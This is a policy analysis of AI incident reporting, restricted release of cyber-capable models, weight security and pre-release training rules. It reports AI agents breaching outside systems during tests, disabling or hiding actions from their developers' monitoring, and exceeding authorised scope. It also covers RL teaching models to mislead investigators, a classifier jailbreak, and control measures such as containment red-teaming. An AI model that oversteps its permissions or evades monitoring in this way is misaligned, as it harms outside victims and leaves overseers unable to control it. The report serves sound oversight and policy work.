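GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, came out about a month before the federal practices. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, government testers and independent researchers, even though several places already had reporting laws. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
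2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting;
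7. make developers plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Tracing agents and keeping data are the least controversial of these. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, and it couldn't have reported their role before then. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, warns in a recital that companies may have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time they notice an incident, so the Code calls for them to keep records beforehand. Rules for near misses, internal incidents, independent investigations and safe harbours are much harder to get right.

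#### Near misses and too many reports

The case for reporting near misses is partly statistical. Suppose one kind of containment failure causes serious harm once in every hundred times. On average, about 99 harmless failures will occur before a government that hears only about harm gets its first report. A government that also hears about near misses could notice the pattern after three or four failures.

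Aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details and looks for patterns. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than the number of accidents available to study.

The usual objection to incident reporting is that AI regulators would receive too many trivial reports. This has happened in data protection. In 2018, a few months after the EU's data protection law began requiring companies to report breaches within 72 hours, a British regulator said that about a third of the callers to its breach line had incidents below the reporting threshold. Companies were apparently reporting minor incidents to avoid the risk of missing one they had to report.

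The number of AI incident reports looks manageable for now. If six large developers each had 80 incidents a year, about as many as California alleges OpenAI admitted to, the government would receive 480 reports a year, or about nine a week. But that number will grow as companies run more agents, and a broad definition of "incident" could multiply it.

The federal definition of a near miss covers an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and a control incident need not hurt anyone. The visa applications would therefore be an incident under federal guidance but only a near miss under a definition based on harm. Every blocked attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions might count as a federal near miss, and a large developer could have thousands of those a day. A definition this broad is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be a poor basis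 for fines.

A law could instead require a prompt report whenever an agent acts without authority on a real outside system or disables its developer's monitoring. Companies wouldn't have to estimate how much harm an incident could have caused, and all three of this year's cases would qualify. Developers could report less serious events in batches. Large developers already must send California a quarterly summary of internal-use risks, so the extra work should be modest. Such a combination wouldn't be unusual. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

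#### Incidents nobody outside can see

All three cases happened during tests, before any customer was involved. The American laws already cover internal incidents to some extent, since their report forms include questions about internal use and their definitions don't require the developer to have released the model. But the laws also require harm, which excludes most of these events.

SB 53 has two smaller gaps. It counts only a model that "was trained" above the compute threshold, so one that misbehaves during training might not be covered yet. Its clause on deception also excludes tests designed to provoke deception. That exception is reasonable for a sealed test, because researchers would otherwise have to report every successful experiment, but it makes little sense once a model has escaped the test onto someone else's computers.

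The EU Code asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer that kept a model entirely for its own use could argue that it owed the AI Office no report.

Companies may object that compulsory reports on internal tests will discourage testing. A developer that runs realistic evaluations will have more accidents to report than one that runs none, so a regulator that only counts reports would punish the more careful company. The best answer to this serious concern is probably for regulators to be suspicious of a developer that reports nothing. Aviation regulators don't assume that an airline with few reports is safe, since its crews may be afraid to speak up.

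Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers can't see what users do with them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want to extend reporting duties to the other companies that help put a model into use. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. New York's compute threshold might exclude such models. The extended duty would cover hosting companies and businesses that run agents, which see more of the harm than developers do but know far less about the model. These companies could reasonably report what happened and leave others to determine the cause.

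#### Who investigates

American aviation separates the investigator from the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, can compel evidence, and makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply to these within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff who understand the aircraft, but the board runs the investigation and excludes the companies' lawyers. Investigations of AI incidents would need similar help from developers, since nobody else knows their systems well enough.

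The US Cyber Safety Review Board showed that a voluntary investigation can produce frank findings. It had no power to compel evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service harshly criticized the company's security culture. In January 2025, however, the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another set of intrusions. An investigator for AI incidents would need a firmer legal basis to outlast a change of government.

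Qualified investigators are also scarce, as auditors are. METR and the two government institutes would be obvious candidates, but AISI had an incident of its own in July and could not credibly investigate itself. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading investigators, and that researchers have no reliable method for minimising this. If so, investigators will have to rely on the logs rather than on an agent's own account of what it did.

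GovAI would reserve independent investigation for sufficiently serious events. The Hugging Face incident would surely qualify. The Medicare incident would too, because an agent got into a government system and the developer took weeks to notice. The incident involving twenty incomplete visa forms probably wouldn't qualify, and a written explanation from Anthropic should be enough.

#### Secrecy and shared lessons

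A frank incident report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, so publishing it straight away could help attackers. California and New York both keep the reports out of public records and plan to publish only anonymised totals each year.

That protects companies, but the industry learns very little from it. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still publish a useful account, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an account detailed enough to learn from will often reveal which company it concerns. In serious cases, regulators should probably publish the useful detail even if it identifies the company, after giving the company time to fix the weakness.

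Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have already agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how they do this are unclear. Rivals may be more candid with one another than with a regulator, but a private channel does not help a victim such as Hugging Face or the Australian government.

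#### Protecting companies that report

A good incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. Companies have reason to worry that their reports will be used against them, since the California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI includes the count of 80 incidents that the company gave him.

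The EU Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. It also questions whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because a regulator can use the facts in a report even if it doesn't treat the report as an admission.

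A safe harbour offers stronger protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to affect what companies with billions in revenue disclose.

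Aviation's protection for reporting is fairly narrow. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The regulator can still find that the pilot broke the rules.

The analogy with aviation is imperfect. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer's AI agents mostly endanger other people. A suspended licence can also end a pilot's career, while New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small for a company the size of OpenAI. Protection from state fines alone would therefore give large developers little reason to be candid. They fear private lawsuits more, but protecting them from those could leave victims without compensation.

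The 2022 US law on cyber incidents offers a reasonable compromise. It keeps the report out of court and bars regulators from acting against the company based on information they got only from the report. The company's logs, emails and other existing records are not protected. A similar rule for AI would let OpenAI write frankly to a regulator about Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could still sue and demand the underlying evidence. The protection should lapse if the company reports late or leaves out something important. Otherwise, companies could wait to report until they expected to be caught and still be protected.

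Australia may be the first to try something like this for frontier models. On 12 October a parliamentary committee recommended that the government expand its "limited use" protections, which restrict its use of voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement action against the company that disclosed it. The rapid review called for exploring similar protections, and the government accepted that recommendation. But according to Piper Alderman, the government's 10 November announcement of the planned law didn't mention them.

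## Restricted release and the security of model weights

Incident reports help governments and companies respond after a model has misbehaved. A developer can also limit the damage beforehand by controlling who gets a model and which of its functions they can use. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did this with models that were unusually good at breaking into computers, and for part of June the US government imposed such restrictions on Anthropic.

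### The options between full release and none

| Option | How it works | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | The developer picks the organisations that get the model | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
| Verified users | Anyone may apply for the dangerous functions, and the developer checks who they are and what they do | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| One model, two sets of safeguards | The public gets the model with strong filters, and vetted users get it with fewer | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
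| Delay | The developer holds the model back while it improves the safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, August |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches off a model it has already released | Fable 5, June |

All of these options require the developer to keep the weights on its own servers, where it can filter requests, close accounts and turn the model off, so none of them works for an open-weight model.

The newest option is to sell one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and Fable's answers. If a classifier detects possible cyber misuse, it stops Fable from answering, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who evades them slightly should still get only harmless material.

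Users complained about the false alarms, but the filters seem to reduce performance only slightly in other fields. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the filtered version of its November model scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and the less restricted version 75.3 percent. Anthropic gave only the less restricted version's scores on the cyber tests, where the difference should be much larger.

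### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would give Mythos Preview only to members of its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations had access at first.

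On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 more partners, including power, water and healthcare organisations, from over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. It said that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, so it may have decided only at the end of that testing that they were ready. But the partners had had exclusive access to this class of model for only two months.

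### The export-control directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rules exempt lawful residents as well as US citizens, although CSIS describes the requirement as a block on people who weren't US citizens.

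Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter didn't order it to, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

#### Why the government acted

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

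When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government's public explanation is much less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the body that does such assessments, and said the letter hadn't needed a review by other departments.

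On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger case, though it had an obvious interest in playing the problem down and the government may have had classified evidence. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. If other models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak it describes would score close to zero on the first measure.

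The inclusion of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain. Its users were vetted defenders who already had permission to look for flaws, so a trick for getting past Fable's filters gave them nothing new.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

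Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter, which mentions a commitment to work with the government on releases of these models.

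The early-access process in Executive Order 14409 is still formally voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow it. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

#### Was it lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

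It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control, and that Congress has been considering a bill to change this.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a foreign laboratory could distil a model by collecting its answers. It finds this weak because the rules already exempt compiled programs, which a skilled engineer can also reverse-engineer. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide.

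Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An export rule sorts users by nationality, which is a weak indicator of whether someone is an attacker or a defender.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.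 In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. The company's framework required safeguards against both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take unprompted. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks, then judged its safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent would still have to get past separate classifiers.

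OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" got the model's full cyber abilities. They included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI wouldn't name them. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend access to more defenders later.

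In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting users is a good defence against criminals but does little to stop a model from overstepping an honest engineer's instructions, so holding the model back was the sensible choice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

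### Do defenders get a useful head start?

The main argument for restricted release is that defenders need time to repair their software before attackers get the same abilities. It depends on four claims:

- the model finds flaws faster than people repair them;
- the chosen partners can repair the important ones in time;
- rivals without good safeguards stay behind for long enough;
- neither access to the model nor its weights leak.

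#### Flaws found and flaws repaired

There is strong evidence that software flaws are being found faster than they are being fixed. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about their first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

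Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws, of all severities, that it has reported in open-source software. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

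Over 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled.

In May Anthropic said the number of repairs was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That can't explain the November figure, because all 1,596 flaws from May were more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to those flaws, about three-fifths of them would still have had no known fix. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and they may reasonably ignore minor ones. The true position is therefore better than the table suggests, but it would have to be far better for repairs to be keeping up.

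#### Can the partners repair them in time?

Companies that own their code can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, and they took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos. Some projects asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

A repair also protects nobody until users install it. The security company Eclypsium cites a Verizon report in which the median time for organisations to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. With the two weeks for writing the repair, the total is roughly two months, and half of organisations take longer. So a few months' head start is enough for a flaw that gets immediate attention. Most of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list evidently don't get that attention, and more time won't fix them without more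 people to do the repairs.

#### How far behind are the rivals?

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed frontier closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from matching each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. On the 32-step network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber, so the headline range understates DeepSeek's lag. But a full attempt at a network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, against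 about $85 with Opus 4.6.

If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by four to seven months, an equally capable one would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open developers may take longer to match. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class in six to twelve months.

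A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. It was still well below the best closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, The Decoder reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Its developer, Moonshot, has since published the weights. Better safeguards would have helped only a little because, as CAISI notes, users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round whatever protection it has.

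The lead therefore seems long enough to repair the most important systems, provided their owners started in April, but much too short to clear the backlog.

#### Leaks

The more organisations have access, the more likely it is that an outsider gets in through one of them. Suppose each partner has a 1 percent chance of letting this happen in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent. With 200, it is

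1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. The 1 percent is only an assumption, but it shows why wide access and tight control are hard to combine. The news aggregator Feedbagel lists a headline about unauthorised users reaching Mythos, which is weak evidence that something like this has already happened.

If someone gains unauthorised access to a restricted model, the damage is limited because the developer can spot odd behaviour and close the account. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from customers who use Mythos models so that it can look for misuse. Leaked weights would be far worse, because a thief could run the model privately without filters, and the developer would immediately lose its lead over the thief.

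### Who is left out, and who benefits

#### Companies choose whom to protect

Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks and software firms would hear about their flaws first. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, are major investors in it. The usual reply is that starting with the biggest suppliers also helps people who never get access, because repairing a widely used product protects everyone who uses it. This is a good reason to include Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker reason to include a bank, whose repairs mostly protect the bank and its customers.

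Governments have so far been no more open than companies about whom they select. The June exemption named its trusted partners in an annex to a private letter. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal would address much of the objection, whether a government or a company makes the choice. OpenAI may have good reason not to name its testers, since doing so would show attackers whom to target.

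#### Allies and small defenders

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number. Foreign partners also learned in June that the US government could end their access without notice. Axios reported that the loss of access had set back allies' cyber capabilities, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

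The developers reply that smaller defenders can use public models, which already find many flaws. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. By mid-November, security teams could also apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program. This is a reasonable way to widen access, though a small charity or a town's water company may have nobody with the time to apply or the skill to use the model.

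#### Scarcity as marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also an excellent way to advertise it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about data showing many flaws discovered but few repaired, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The security firm VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories, while its public ledger had listed only 27 repaired flaws for almost three weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that only three of Mozilla's 271 flaws warranted an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue.

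The CVE count is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks, because Mozilla often groups flaws found by its own staff under one entry. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is also normal practice, and publishing them to satisfy sceptics would have been reckless. The best answer to the objection comes from independent testing by AISI, which found that Mythos Preview could complete network attacks no earlier model had managed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) also considered the restriction necessary.

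Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that doesn't mean it invented the danger. Schneier's complaint about the data is still partly valid. Anthropic could let an outside body check the unpublished flaws and confirm the totals without revealing the flaws to anyone else.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Frontier developers have to defend their weights against company insiders, criminals and foreign governments, whose capabilities differ greatly. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

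| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
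| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Because the weights of the largest models take up so much space, a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A closed model of that size, stored at one byte per parameter, would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a limit of ten megabits per second, the copy would take about 26 days, giving the security team a good chance to notice. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

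#### What the rules require

Nearly all the laws and frameworks that CSIS compared include some protection for model weights, but they rarely specify how much. SB 53 sets no minimum, so a company could comply by honestly describing modest security.

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to meet a particular RAND security level.

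#### Could a developer stop a capable state?

Developers probably could not stop a state that made stealing their model weights a priority. RAND thought that reaching its fifth security level would take years and help from national security agencies. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it excluded state-backed groups that target the company specifically from the threats the standard was meant to stop. Developers don't publish enough about their defences for outsiders to say how much has changed.

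Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued after the November elections that China may already be stealing American companies' model weights (Wiblin). He offered no evidence, and a victim might not know about a theft or might keep quiet about it.

The models have also made RAND's levels harder to apply. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated research company at a typical cost of $168, so a small criminal group with a stolen or unfiltered model might now carry out attacks that RAND expected only from much larger teams. A developer's own agents are also a new kind of insider threat. An agent that can disable monitoring, as some of OpenAI's could, might be able to copy weights or help someone else obtain them.

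Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and expects support from both parties. A law that required RAND's fifth security level immediately would in effect stop frontier training, because nobody can meet that level yet. Requiring the fourth level by a fixed date, with government specialists testing the defences, is more realistic. The most determined states could still steal a model, so restricted release should be judged mainly by how well it keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and weaker states.

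## Rules for training and internal use

Restricted release controls who outside a company may use a model. Before a developer decides whether to restrict release, its own staff and agents may have worked with the model for months, and few legal duties apply during that period.

### Where the duties begin

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. One duty can apply earlier, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the test for systemic risk, which may happen before training ends.

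One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that aren't binding in themselves) also exempts a developer's own model when it is used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a developer's code is arguably essential to its products, though the drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind.

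California's SB 53 has a similar trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it is still training or testing, or that it uses only internally.

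Large developers must also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law doesn't specify what an assessment has to test, and staff can keep using the model whatever the summary contains.

Legislators had sensible reasons to start at release. A release has a public date, whereas a model in training changes constantly, and a regulator would have to decide which version to examine. Much of the early concern was also about criminals using a model, and a company can identify the employees who use its models internally. This reasoning still applies to misuse by outsiders, but it applies poorly to a model that acts outside human control, because the developer's own network is the first place it could do so.

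### Is release too late?

People who want rules to apply before release argue that companies use their most capable models internally first, that these models can do harm there, and that they increasingly help build their successors.

The first point is well supported, at least for Anthropic. The evaluator METR had staff working there from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The models behind the faster progress it found were all unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These internal models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could argue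 this, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The attack on Hugging Face during an internal test shows that harm can occur before release. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though that count may include agents customers were using. METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

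### How much of the research AI does

The third point, that AI increasingly does the developer's own research, is harder to measure. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these percentages on ratings by its own models.

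The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

How fast models improve is a better test. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace, although thezvi recalls that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

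The estimate depends heavily on the method. Scores on Anthropic's capability index gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has to produce the whole doubling itself.

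Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That seems hard to reconcile with a pace that has only doubled, but both can be roughly right if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose it makes a share *s* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/12)

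For the pace to double, *s* has to be about 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent infinitely fast, the overall pace would be only about 2.2 times the old one. To go faster still, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work. This estimate is rough, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the 12-fold figure describes the newest model rather than the whole year.

The remainder might be hard to speed up. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three possible bottlenecks and considers none of them decisive: diminishing returns to new ideas, the need to retrain each model from scratch, and the cost of experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but readers can't examine its analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

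Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to withhold the evidence from the public than from a regulator. A regulator might well want it because, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), only the private version of Anthropic's August report included the statement that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible".

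AI is clearly speeding up research at one leading developer, but the evidence that it could soon do the research alone is much weaker. McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Most of the gain so far comes from people using models as assistants.

### Checks before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The long-term goal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is full safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear power. Reinforcement learning is a natural place to start because the model is already using tools and trying to complete tasks at that stage, so it can break out of its environment during training.

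The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines. Developers would:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them;
- track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress;
- hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders;
- let models from unfinished training runs attack the containment system to find its gaps;
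- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them;
- monitor runs live, with alerts that can pause one automatically.

Hiding the reasoning from graders is meant to preserve the useful warnings it contains. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave those warnings out.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other rules for the initial training and for use by its staff. They also don't give an outsider the power to reject a safety case, so a company that wants to continue an expensive run would be judging its own argument for doing so.

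### Evaluation before internal use

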